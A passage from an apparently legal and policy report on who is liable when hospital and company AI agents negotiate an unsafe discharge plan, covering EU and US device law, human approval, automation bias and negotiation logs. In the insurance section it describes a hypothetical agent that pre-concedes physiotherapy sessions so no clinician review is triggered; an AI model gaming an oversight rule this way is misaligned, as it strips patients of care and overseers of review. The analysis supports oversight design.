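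These rules work partly because the three products do not negotiate. The sensor measures, the algorithm decides and the pump carries out the command. In February 2026, the FDA cleared a Medtronic MiniMed algorithm that has no user interface, so people adjust their settings through a compatible pump or app (*510(k) Clearance Letter*, 2026). The FDA can ask the maker of such an algorithm to show that the other products suit it, because the algorithm determines the dose. In the heart patient's case, neither agent determined the plan alone, so neither maker is in the same position as the algorithm's maker.

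### The EU's rules for combinations

The EU's Medical Device Regulation applies general principles to all combinations. Under section 14.1 of its Annex I, if a manufacturer intends its device for use with other devices or equipment, the whole combination, including the connection, must be safe and must not impair the devices' performance. The manufacturer must state any restrictions on the label or in the instructions. Section 14.5 adds that devices meant to operate together must be reliably and safely compatible.

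Each manufacturer must meet these requirements for its own device, but cannot do so by considering that device alone. If two devices are safe separately but dangerous together, both manufacturers may have breached section 14.1. This goes further than the product liability directive, under which the effect of other products is only one factor a court considers in judging each product.

Article 22 covers companies that combine devices and sell them as a *system*, a set of products meant to work together for a specific medical purpose. The company must declare that it checked the devices' compatibility, followed their manufacturers' instructions and verified its own work. If it includes a device without the EU's CE safety marking, or combines devices in a way that conflicts with their original purpose, it takes on a manufacturer's duties for the whole system.

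Nobody sold the hospital's agent and the company's agent as a system, so nobody has to make an Article 22 declaration. Article 22 would apply if, for example, a supplier sold hospitals a "home recovery package" containing both agents, even if they produced the same plan. The patient would then have a single company to question about the combination.

Incident reporting has a similar weakness, because the EU regulation does not require companies whose devices act together to agree on who handles complaints. The FDA does require this for insulin algorithms. In the EU, manufacturers must report serious incidents to the national authority within 15 days of learning of them, or 10 days if someone dies or suffers an unanticipated serious deterioration in health. The EU's earlier reporting guidelines asked each manufacturer to submit a report when devices from different companies caused an incident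 together.

The makers of the two agents might also deny that there was an incident to report. The regulation's definition covers malfunctions, side effects, inadequate information from the manufacturer, and mistakes that a product's design leads users to make. Neither agent malfunctioned, so the patient would have to point to the form that led the hospital to enter one limit per term, or to instructions that did not mention dangerous pairs of terms. A manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must report it anyway, which should settle the question in the patient's favour.

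### When is a negotiating agent a medical device?

Software is a medical device in the EU if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, treatment, monitoring or prediction. General software does not become a device just because a hospital uses it, and EU guidance excludes ordinary systems for admissions, appointments and billing. But software can be a device even if it does not act directly on the patient's body. In *Snitem* (C-329/16, 2017), the Court of Justice held that a program was a device if it used a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses.

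In the United States, a 2016 statute excludes software for administrative support, including admissions and appointment schedules. It also excludes some software that advises health professionals, if the software meets four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing
- it displays or analyses medical information
- it supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment
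- it lets the professional review the basis of its advice independently, without relying mainly on the software

The FDA revised its guidance on this exclusion, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. The agency now tolerates software that gives a doctor only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The change does not help the makers of the two hospital agents, which fail the third and fourth conditions because no doctor received a recommendation. Failing those conditions does not automatically make the agents devices, because a device must also have a medical purpose. The FDA looks at what software does, so selling it as an "agent" makes no difference.

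| What the agent does | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Books nurses at intervals a clinician has set | Not a device | Not a device |
| Recommends a discharge plan to a doctor and shows its reasons | Probably a device | Not a device if it meets the four conditions |
| Uses the patient's record to settle the discharge date and the interval between checks | Probably a device | Probably a device |

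The hospital's agent fits the last row if it judges from the record whether a patient is stable enough to leave. If a doctor makes that judgement and the agent only looks for a place at home, the supplier can argue that it sells bed-management software, and the company can make a similar argument about staff scheduling. Both arguments are weak once the agents bargain over medical terms, since the interval between checks determines how soon someone notices that a heart patient is getting worse. But the result still depends on how the makers describe their products, which gives them a reason to describe only bed management and staff scheduling and not mention patients.

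Freyer and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming regulatory barriers to the implementation of AI agents in healthcare*, argue that device approval suits agents poorly because assessors expect a product with a narrow, fixed purpose, whereas an agent can perform many tasks with little supervision. They suggest that in the short term, regulators could choose not to enforce some requirements, or could treat some agents as something other than devices. In the longer term, agents might qualify the way doctors do, gaining independence as they prove themselves under supervision.

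The long-term proposal would have protected the heart patient better than the short-term ones. If clinicians had reviewed the agent's first hundred plans, they would have refused the first one that combined day 3 with 48-hour checks, and the hospital would have learned that a rule was missing. Relaxed enforcement would remove the outside check without replacing it. But even a supervised agent qualifies by working with the partners it happens to meet during training. If every company in that period offered daily checks, the hospital would discover the problem only later.

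### Where device law and the AI Act overlap

A device that uses AI may have to meet both the medical device rules and the AI Act. The MDCG (2025), a group of national device regulators chaired by the European Commission, explained the overlap in non-binding guidance issued jointly with the EU's AI Board. Such a device is high-risk under the AI Act if it needs an outside assessment, which a *notified body* carries out. Devices in class IIa and above need this assessment, but few in class I, the lowest class, do. Being high-risk under the AI Act does not move a device into a higher device class.

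Software that informs treatment decisions is normally in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An agent that settles discharge plans for heart patients would therefore need a notified body and count as high-risk.

The monitoring company may avoid both, because it built its agent for its own use. Health institutions can make devices for themselves without a notified body under certain conditions, such as that no equivalent product on the market would meet their patients' needs. The MDCG confirms that such a device is not high-risk through this route. The company would have to show that it is a health institution and uses the agent only internally, which is debatable when the agent negotiates with hospitals. If it succeeds, building the agent will have reduced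 its duties under the AI Act but exposed it to strict liability as a manufacturer.

The AI Act adds one requirement that applies directly to combinations of devices. According to the MDCG, the main change to monitoring after sale is the need to detect, where relevant, interaction with other AI systems, including other devices and software. The hospital's supplier would have to study how its agent interacts with others. It could do this well only if hospitals sent it the agreed plans together with what happened to the patients.

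The guidance also says that if a device falls under both the AI Act's product route and its list of high-risk uses, the product route alone should prevail. This probably determines only which *conformity assessment* (the check a product must pass before sale) the manufacturer goes through, because the statement appears in an answer about that assessment. A broader reading could deprive the patient of the right to an explanation, which applies only to listed uses.

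MedTech Europe, which represents device makers, had asked legislators to apply the AI requirements through device law alone so that manufacturers would avoid a double set of rules. It objected when the May 2026 agreement on amending the AI Act did not do so (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026). Taylor Wessing, a law firm, explains that the agreement lets the Commission limit AI Act requirements where device law already imposes equivalent ones. Until the Commission does so, manufacturers must satisfy both sets of rules.

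In December 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying the device rules and changing how the AI Act lists them (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025). Taylor Wessing expects that the AI Act would then apply to devices only to a limited extent. Parliament's health committee kept most of the proposal (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*), and the full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026 (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026).

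The main danger of this reform for patients is that hospitals could lose their duties as deployers if devices leave the main part of the AI Act. Device law mostly binds manufacturers, so it may not replace those duties unless legislators add them. Sparing manufacturers duplicate paperwork is reasonable, but device law has little equivalent to a hospital's duty to supervise its agent.

### What this means for the heart patient

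If a court decides that both agents are medical devices, Section 14.1 requires each maker to ensure that the combination is safe. Neither maker could claim that it intended its agent for use alone, because a negotiating agent always works with another party's system. The monitoring company also could not avoid this duty by arguing that it built its agent in-house, because in-house devices must still meet the relevant safety requirements in Annex I.

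Manufacturers must first make the design safe, then add protective measures such as alarms, and rely on information for users only for the risks that remain. The supplier might reply that its agent is safe if hospitals write proper mandates, and that its instructions told them to. But if the software could have blocked the dangerous plan, those instructions were not enough.

A breach of section 14.1 would also help the patient claim compensation, because it should trigger the product liability directive's presumption of a defect. The patient would then not need to persuade the court that the public expects software to check how medical terms interact. If both makers had breached the section, the presumption would apply to both agents, although each maker could try to rebut it or establish a defence.

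No court has applied section 14.1 to agents that met through an open protocol. A court might limit the section to partners the manufacturer identified or could readily have identified. Even under that narrower reading, the supplier of a discharge agent should have expected the agent to bargain with home-monitoring companies.

### Which features carry over to negotiating agents?

The largest gap in the hospital case would be filled by a named integrator, one organisation that must check whether the parts work together. The hospital is the natural choice because it selects the monitoring company and already owes its patients a duty it cannot delegate. Besides having clinicians review the possible plans, the hospital would need to test its agent against the company's, so their contract would have to require the company to supply a test version of its agent.

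Declared partners would also suit the hospital, since it probably works with only a few monitoring companies. Its agent could refuse to negotiate with any agent, or any new version of one, that the hospital had not tested. If ten partners each updated their agents monthly, the hospital would need 120 rounds of testing a year, which is manageable if software runs the tests. The same rule would make a consumer's shopping agent much less useful, because its main advantage is that it can buy from sellers it has never dealt with.

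Shared incident data is the easiest feature to copy because it does not restrict the bargaining. The hospital and the company could agree to report every serious deterioration under a negotiated plan to each other, and decide in advance who investigates. They would need a legal basis for sharing health data. If they had done this from the start, someone could have noticed the pattern after the first few injuries, though too late to help those patients.

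### What fails when agents meet at runtime

The insulin rules assume that makers know, before they sell anything, which types of product will connect. Agents that use A2A can start bargaining within seconds of finding each other. An agent card can help establish who owns the other agent, which is part of what the FDA means by secure pairing, but it does not show that anyone has tested the two agents together.

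Testing is also harder when an agent's answers vary. If two agents reach a dangerous deal once in every 1,000 negotiations, 300 test runs have a 74% chance of missing it. The hospital would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and would have to repeat them for each partner and whenever either side changed its model.

Free text causes a different problem. A pump can reject a command for 500 units because it is outside the permitted range, but no range applies to a sentence such as "We will arrange suitable follow-up." The hospital's agent might take this to mean daily checks, while the company's agent means checks every 48 hours. The organisations could let the agents talk freely but require them to record the final plan in fixed fields, which ordinary code can compare with a list of forbidden combinations. This check would have stopped the 9% plan, but it would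 not catch a promise that has no field, such as a phone call on the first evening, or a false statement that led one agent to concede.

A safe fallback is also less useful in a negotiation. The pump changes to its preset rate when it loses the connection, but the hospital's and company's agents exchanged every message, so no technical fault would have triggered a fallback. The hospital could add a fallback for failed talks that keeps the patient on the ward until a person decides. But then the company's agent could refuse daily checks with little consequence for the company, because the hospital would continue caring for the patient. The FDA did not have to consider this for insulin systems, because a pump gains nothing by holding out for a different dose.

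## Does requiring human approval settle who is responsible?

Having a person accept each agreement before it takes effect is a simpler safeguard than testing every pair of agents. It also gives the patient someone to ask for an explanation of the plan. But the approver can only answer for what they saw, which may have been one term of the plan for a few seconds, so their approval may not settle who is responsible for all of it.

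### What the approver approves

An approval rule can require each organisation to approve its own agent's concessions, require someone to approve the final combined terms, or let the agents act alone unless an outcome crosses a threshold.

Suppose each agent must ask a clinician before it concedes a term. The company has offered discharge on day 5 with checks every 48 hours, and the hospital's agent asks a cardiologist whether it may accept the longer interval. The cardiologist sees that the company's offer keeps the patient in hospital until day 5, and agrees. Meanwhile, the company's agent asks a nurse whether it may accept discharge on day 3. The nurse sees that the hospital's offer includes daily checks, and also agrees.

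The cardiologist has approved a plan with a 4% risk and the nurse one with a 2% risk. The agents then combine the two concessions into the 9% plan. Each clinician assumed the safer version of the other side's terms, reasonably, because that was the current offer. A court would find it hard to call either of them careless. The mistake was to ask each clinician to approve one term while the other could still change.

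| Approval rule | What a reviewer sees | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Each side approves its own concession | One changed term and the other side's last offer | Both approve, and the 9% plan goes ahead |
| Someone approves the final terms | Day 3 with checks every 48 hours | Refusal |
| Approval only beyond a limit for each term | Nothing, because both terms are within their limits | The 9% plan goes ahead |
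| Approval only above a 5% risk for the whole plan | The plan and its estimated risk | Refusal |

Requiring approval of the final terms is the safest of these options, provided the approval comes before the agent accepts, because the hospital may be bound once it does. Requiring approval only above a threshold saves time, but setting a separate limit for each term repeats the mistake in the mandates. A threshold for the whole plan's risk would work, but somebody must first estimate that risk, and a hospital that has the estimate could simply forbid the plan.

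The same problem arises inside a single company. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an email outside the company. Each action is harmless alone, but together they may leak data. A person who approves the email judges only that action, and the steps before it may already have broken a rule. The paper therefore treats approval as one step that a wider policy can require. The policy has to specify when to ask for approval and what the reviewer needs to see.

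### Do reviewers catch errors?

Even a reviewer who sees the whole plan may accept a bad one because a machine proposed it. Psychologists call this *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it.

The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

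Training does not remove the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct ones.

Better presentation helps somewhat. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial published in 2026, gave 72 physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained serious errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on three other models' judgement. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be small.

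Other studies are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks from their own work, while many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the answer and an incentive to hurry. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared West Point cadets with the general public and found automation bias in fewer than one in ten cases in either group. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, researchers could not distinguish notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not. This is good evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot, but it does not measure how often they would have caught an error.

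A hospital that wants real review should therefore use its own clinicians and make it easy for them to disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. If accepting a discharge plan takes one click and refusing it means phoning the monitoring company, the hospital should expect few refusals.

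### How often people let agents act

Most of these experiments gave people a handful of cases. Someone who supervises agents may get hundreds of approval requests, as programmers already do. By default, the coding agent Claude Code used to ask its user before taking many kinds of action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests and that 25% of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

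Most requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people had stopped reading. Anthropic tested this more directly with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

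Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most requests with the automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose. A cardiologist reviewing a real patient's plan would probably do better than 13.6%. But the decline over a session should concern any hospital that sends its doctors a long queue.

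Claude Code users rejected 39% of complete plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections may only have reflected a change of mind. Still, the gap suggests that people look harder at a whole proposal than at one step of it, which is another reason to ask for approval of the final terms. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often when something looks unusual, so they also seem to be selective about what they check.

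### Six hundred plans a day

Suppose a large hospital group's agents reach 600 negotiated outcomes a day. A reviewer who opens the patient's record and thinks about how the terms interact needs perhaps four minutes for each. That is 40 hours of review a day, enough to occupy five clinicians for eight hours without a break. At 20 seconds each, one person could review them all in 3.3 hours, but the check would be nominal because the reviewer would only have time to read the terms and click.

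If six of the 600 plans are dangerous and the reviewer catches 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, about five get through each day. Adding a second reviewer with the same catch rate at the other organisation would raise the share caught to only about 25% if the two work independently, and to less if each relies on the other.

A threshold for the whole plan that referred one plan in ten for human approval would reduce the load to 60 plans, or four hours at four minutes each. In the hospital case, a cardiologist could check all four possible plans once, in advance, in 16 minutes, but this becomes impractical when there are many terms.

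*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common classification that fits these choices. A person *in the loop* approves each decision, a person *on the loop* watches and steps in for exceptions, and a person *over the loop* sets the objectives and reviews overall performance. Baum, Kiener and colleagues argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) that people who use agents need to do more of their work over the loop. Approving every action removes the benefit of using an agent, while reviewing overall results may reveal a harm too late. They would have the person in charge specify the agent's purposes, its limits and when it must ask, then read what it did and revise these instructions. For the hospital, the most important approval would be a clinician's approval of the mandate.

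### The moral crumple zone

Suppose the hospital chooses the 20-second check anyway, and a ward doctor accepts the 9% plan. After the injury, investigators find the doctor's name beside the plan.

The doctor is in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it. This protects the system, and the people who designed and run it, at that person's expense.

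Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the reading the operators used instead misled them into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed "human error" in a front-page headline. The operators did make mistakes, which Elish does not deny, but managers had ignored filters that kept clogging, and designers had built a control room that hid critical information from the operators.

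The ward doctor is in a similar position. Managers decided how many plans the doctor would review, and the software supplier decided what the screen would show. If the screen did not display the patient's risk, the doctor had little chance of noticing the problem in 20 seconds.

The doctor's approval can strengthen one of the patient's legal claims and weaken others, even if the check is nominal and makes the plan no safer. A hospital is vicariously liable for a negligent doctor but not for an AI agent, so careless approval could give the patient a stronger claim against the hospital for the €400,000. But the agents' makers could argue that a person made the final decision, which would make it harder to prove that a defect in either agent caused the injury. The two organisations could also argue that the decision was not "solely" automated under data protection law, though that argument should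 fail under the reasoning in *SCHUFA* if the doctor nearly always accepts what the agents propose.

The usual reply to Elish is that a named approver is better than none. The patient can at least find out whom to ask, and someone who knows they will have to explain a decision may take more care over it. Baum and colleagues strengthen this reply by distinguishing being *answerable*, which means owing others an explanation, from deserving blame. On their account, a person who puts an agent to work is answerable for what it does even if they are not at fault, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions. Lack of control over a particular deal therefore doesn't excuse them from explaining it.

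This meets part of Elish's objection, because someone can answer for a failure without becoming a scapegoat. But Baum and colleagues have in mind a person who sets the agent's instructions and can change them, and they reject "oversight theatre", in which people only go through the motions. In the hospital case, the manager who wrote the mandate fits that description, as does the manager's counterpart at the company. Each can explain why their own mandate lacked a rule about the other term. The ward doctor can explain only 20 seconds of reading, and making the doctor answer for the whole plan would create the kind of scapegoat Elish describes.

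A named approver can fairly answer for a plan only if they had the time and information to judge it and the freedom to refuse it. The AI Act requires overseers to have competence, training and authority, but an employer can still punish them for refusing. McClune (2026) argues in *AI's human in the loop means you* that the systems penalise the person who overrides them. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), California Governor Newsom vetoed a bill on 30 September 2026 that dealt with protection for clinicians who override decision software and with responsibility when they do not.

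### Insurers, hospitals and the clinician in between

In US health insurance, AI systems already work for opposing sides. KFF's *The AI Arms Race in Administrative Health Care* (2026) describes hospitals and doctors using AI to code and bill for treatment, and insurers using AI to review and deny claims. This is a looser kind of negotiation than two agents bargaining in messages, because the two sides mostly exchange claims, refusals and appeals.

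Insurers and billing companies blame each other's systems for higher health costs. *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association attributes about $942 million in extra spending over two years to AI billing tools and found no matching increase in treatment. The tools' vendors reply that doctors had been recording too little for years and that the software corrects this. Both could be partly right, since more complete records also produce higher bills.

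California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed physician or another competent health professional to make any decision to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity (PlainStamp's *California SB 1120*). Insurers can still use AI in the review and can approve requests without a clinician.

Four more states passed laws in 2025 against insurers using AI to deny care, and Arizona's requires a health care provider to review each case independently before a denial, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). But by April 2026, only nine states had laws specifically on AI in coverage decisions, according to a KFF study reported by Digital Health Insights. These laws also don't cover many patients, because federal law usually exempts employers from state insurance rules when they insure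 their own staff (Becker's *Federal vs. state AI rules*).

Congress had passed no significant law on AI in health care by May 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026). One pending bill, summarised in Skeete's *Doctors Not AI Act of 2026*, would require a licensed professional to decide every denial that involves medical judgement and would forbid insurers from presuming that the AI is right. The Trump administration, by contrast, has asked Congress to override many state AI laws (KFF, *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review*, 2026), and an earlier executive order had the same aim. The National Health Law Program argues in *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* that such an order cannot override state law by itself.

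Requiring a licensed clinician does not guarantee a real review. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an algorithm, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. SB 1120 requires the clinician to consider the patient's history and circumstances, which nobody can do in a second. But an outsider would need the insurer's timing data to discover that reviews were this short.

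Agents could also avoid the rule through negotiation. Suppose a hospital's agent asks for ten physiotherapy sessions and the insurer's agent offers six. That offer would modify the patient's care, so a clinician must decide. But if the hospital's agent has learned that requests for six are approved at once, it may ask for six from the start. The insurer then approves the request in full, so SB 1120 requires no clinician on its side, and the patient still gets four fewer sessions. Lawmakers wrote the rule for a decision by one party, but here the patient loses the sessions because the hospital's agent, which is supposed to ask for them, conceded them in advance.

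### The Überlingen collision

A human decision can also make matters worse if it changes only one half of a plan that two systems have coordinated. This happened on the night of 1 July 2002 near Überlingen, in southern Germany, when a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane collided. All 71 people on board, many of them schoolchildren, died.

Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby planes and advises pilots how to avoid them. When two such aircraft are on course to collide, their systems exchange signals so that one advises its crew to climb and the other advises its crew to descend. That night, a controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS advised the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The DHL crew followed TCAS, but the Russian crew followed the controller,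 who repeated his instruction without knowing what TCAS had advised. Both planes descended and collided.

Germany's air accident investigators gave two immediate causes in 2004: the controller had noticed the conflict too late, and the Russian crew had descended against the TCAS advice. They also found underlying causes. The controller was alone at two workstations because Skyguide, the Swiss company that employed him, had for years tolerated one controller resting during quiet nights. Maintenance work had disabled a visual collision warning. It had also disabled the main telephone lines, so colleagues in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not reach him. The international rules and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory about whether a crew should obey TCAS or the controller.

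The controller was the human nearest to the collision, and in 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children in it killed him. The courts held more distant parties responsible. In 2006, a German court held Germany liable to the Russian airline, because controlling the airspace was the state's task and Germany had not validly handed it to Skyguide. Germany appealed, and the parties later settled. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide managers of negligent homicide and acquitted four other employees. In Spain, victims' families won product liability claims against two American companies behind the TCAS equipment, and the Supreme Court upheld their win in 2015.

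Courts sometimes hold the operator responsible. Seventeen months before the Überlingen collision, two Japan Airlines planes nearly collided after a trainee controller gave an instruction to the wrong plane and its crew followed him instead of TCAS. About 100 people were injured. Japan's Supreme Court upheld the convictions of the trainee and his supervisor in 2010.

In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, clarified that pilots must follow a TCAS advisory even if a controller tells them to do something else. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

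Something similar could happen in the hospital. Suppose the agents had agreed on discharge on day 5 with checks every 48 hours, which carries a 4% risk. On day 3, a ward doctor who needs the bed decides the patient is well enough to leave. The doctor may be thinking of the usual early discharge with daily checks, which carries a 2% risk. But the company still has a nurse scheduled to visit every 48 hours, so the doctor has created the 9% plan by overruling the agents on one term.

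Hospitals should not copy the aviation rule directly. Pilots can defer to TCAS because its designers made sure the two manoeuvres are safe together, and there is no time to discuss them. Nobody has made sure the agents' terms are safe together, and a patient can wait on the ward while people discuss the plan. A doctor should therefore always be able to stop a plan, but changing one term should suspend the whole agreement until both organisations approve the new combination.

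## What records are needed to reconstruct the negotiation?

A court has to find out what happened between the two agents before it can decide who was negligent or what caused the heart patient's injury. Nobody watched the negotiation, so no one can testify about it. Yao thinks the interaction log (the record of messages, offers and actions) is better evidence than speculation about what a user intended or what happened inside a neural network.

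But the messages establish only part of what the court needs to know.

| What the court needs to know | Best record | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted, and for whom | A verified identity for each agent and its owner | Both organisations |
| What each agent was allowed to accept | Its mandate at the time, with earlier versions | Each organisation, for its own agent |
| What each message said | The text as sent and as received | Both organisations |
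| What each agent knew | Everything its model had in front of it at each turn | Each organisation, for its own agent |
| What each agent would have accepted instead | None, so an expert has to work it out | Nobody |

The records need to include a dated history of each agent's mandate, because owners may change it during the negotiation. In the server purchase described earlier, the owner lowered the limit to $10,000 during the talks. A file containing only that final limit would make it look as if the agent had ignored its instructions.

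The record of what information an agent had is the easiest to lose. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, explain that the text the software assembles for the model at each turn usually disappears with the request unless someone has arranged to log it. Suppose a cardiologist had written "daily checks" in the patient's notes and the software left that page out of the text. The main fault would lie in the software, but no one could tell that from the messages between the agents.

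The last row is the hardest because both mandates permitted all four discharge plans, including the safest, which had a 1% risk. The documents therefore prove that the agents could have agreed on that plan, but not that they would have.

### Two logs of one conversation

The two organisations' logs can differ even if both are honest. Suppose the company's agent accepts an offer, but the connection fails and the agent resends the acceptance a minute later. The company's log contains both acceptances, but the hospital's contains only the second. If the hospital's agent withdrew the offer during that minute, there appears to be a deal according to the company's log but not according to the hospital's, where the only acceptance came after the withdrawal.

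Some problems can be seen only by someone who has both agents' logs. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank whose advisory agent has seen confidential information about a deal and then passes a task to a trading agent. Neither agent breaks a rule alone, but together they breach the barrier between the two departments. A bank's compliance officer can read both logs, but nobody has the authority to read the logs of both a hospital and an independent company.

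Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations in this position share an identity system and a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. They also recommend that each organisation sign the record of its own agents' actions with a cryptographic signature that only it can make and anyone can check. The signature commits the organisation to that account, but does not prove that the actions happened. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) adds signed receipts, which would settle the dispute over the repeated acceptance. Its method can establish who wrote a message and whether the other side acknowledged it, but is not designed to reconstruct what happened inside either agent.

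### Trade secrets and privacy

A complete shared log would reveal what each side needs to keep private to bargain. If the hospital could read the company's mandate, it would know in every later negotiation how much the company was willing to concede. The log would also contain the patient's medical data, much of which the company has no reason to see. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) describes a commercial case in which confidentiality between the parties determines what their shared record can contain.

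One partial solution is to log a *hash* of each message, a short code calculated from the text that changes if anyone alters it. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes that the receiving organisation record which agent made a request, which model acted, when and with what tool, along with a hash of the details. An auditor can then see that a request was made without reading its details. If an owner later produces the text, anyone can use the hash to check that it is the original.

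Hashing the interval between checks may not keep it secret, because it has only two possible values. A reader could hash "24" and "48" and see which result matches the recorded hash, unless the designer mixes in random data before hashing. If the owner has deleted the original text, the hash proves only that the text existed.

A court can order the parties to disclose more than they would choose to, and the product liability directive already requires disclosure from defendants. The court could also appoint one expert to read both mandates in confidence and report only whether the mandates allowed the 9% plan and what the agents do when someone adds the missing rule.

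### Replaying the negotiation

Mills & Reeve report that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects experts to help prove causation by experiment. For a negotiation, the expert would restore both agents to a chosen moment, change one side's choice, let them continue, and repeat this many times. For the but-for test, the share of runs that end differently estimates the probability that the outcome depended on the original choice.

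*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool that does this for a single agent. It keeps every step before the chosen one, changes that step, and has the agent make all its later decisions again. The tool can change the agent's action, the information the agent received, its message history or its model. It reports each probability with a confidence interval.

The expert's choice of what to change can decide the case. Suppose the expert replaces the hospital agent's concession on the checks with a refusal and runs the rest of the negotiation 200 times. In 120 runs, the agents settle on day 3 with daily checks, which carries a 2% risk. In the other 80, the hospital's agent concedes a few messages later and the agents agree to the original plan, which carries a 9% risk. The refusal avoids the dangerous plan in 60% of runs, but the average risk across all 200 is still 4.8%. On the assumptions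 used earlier, the probability that the concession caused the injury is 47%, so the patient fails the but-for test.

When the expert in the earlier example added the missing rule to the hospital's mandate, the probability was 71%. An agent that has to follow the rule cannot give in later. Changing the mandate is the right experiment for a negligence claim, but the hospital's lawyers would have an obvious reason to present the other one.

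More runs also make the estimate more precise. If the expert had stopped after 20 runs and 12 had avoided the plan, the 95% confidence interval for the 60% would be 39% to 78%. With 200 runs and the same percentage, it would be 53% to 67%. But more runs cannot correct errors caused by differences between the replay and the original negotiation.

### Why a replay may differ from the original

Language models often give different answers to the same input. Shah notes that models on a provider's servers can do this even at the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because the servers process requests in batches of different sizes, which slightly changes the arithmetic. Shah's tool therefore reports how often a replay reproduces the original action. An expert should likewise begin by replaying the negotiation repeatedly with nothing changed. If the agents almost never reach the 9% plan again,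 either the original deal was a rare accident or the replay is missing something that influenced the deal.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found that experts could easily get this check wrong. They saved simulated tasks partway through, restored copies, and continued them with a fixed program in place of a language model. The copies departed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when the simulated tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. Yet the copies always agreed with one another, because they all started from the same position in a sequence of random numbers, which differed from the original's position. Saving the original's position along with everything else removed every difference.

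Two experts whose replays match could therefore both be wrong about what happened. However, the final result was the same in every case, and only the steps leading to it differed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test whether such differences would change a language model's behaviour.

Experts who replay a negotiation with one step changed must also choose whether to sample every later decision again or reuse the random draws from the original run. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) compared the two methods in a four-step example with a known answer. When later decisions were sampled again, an irrelevant step appeared to have exactly the same effect as the decisive one. Reusing the original draws showed no effect for irrelevant steps, but in about one run in ten it also showed none for the decisive step. A single replay that shows no effect is therefore weak evidence that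 a concession made no difference.

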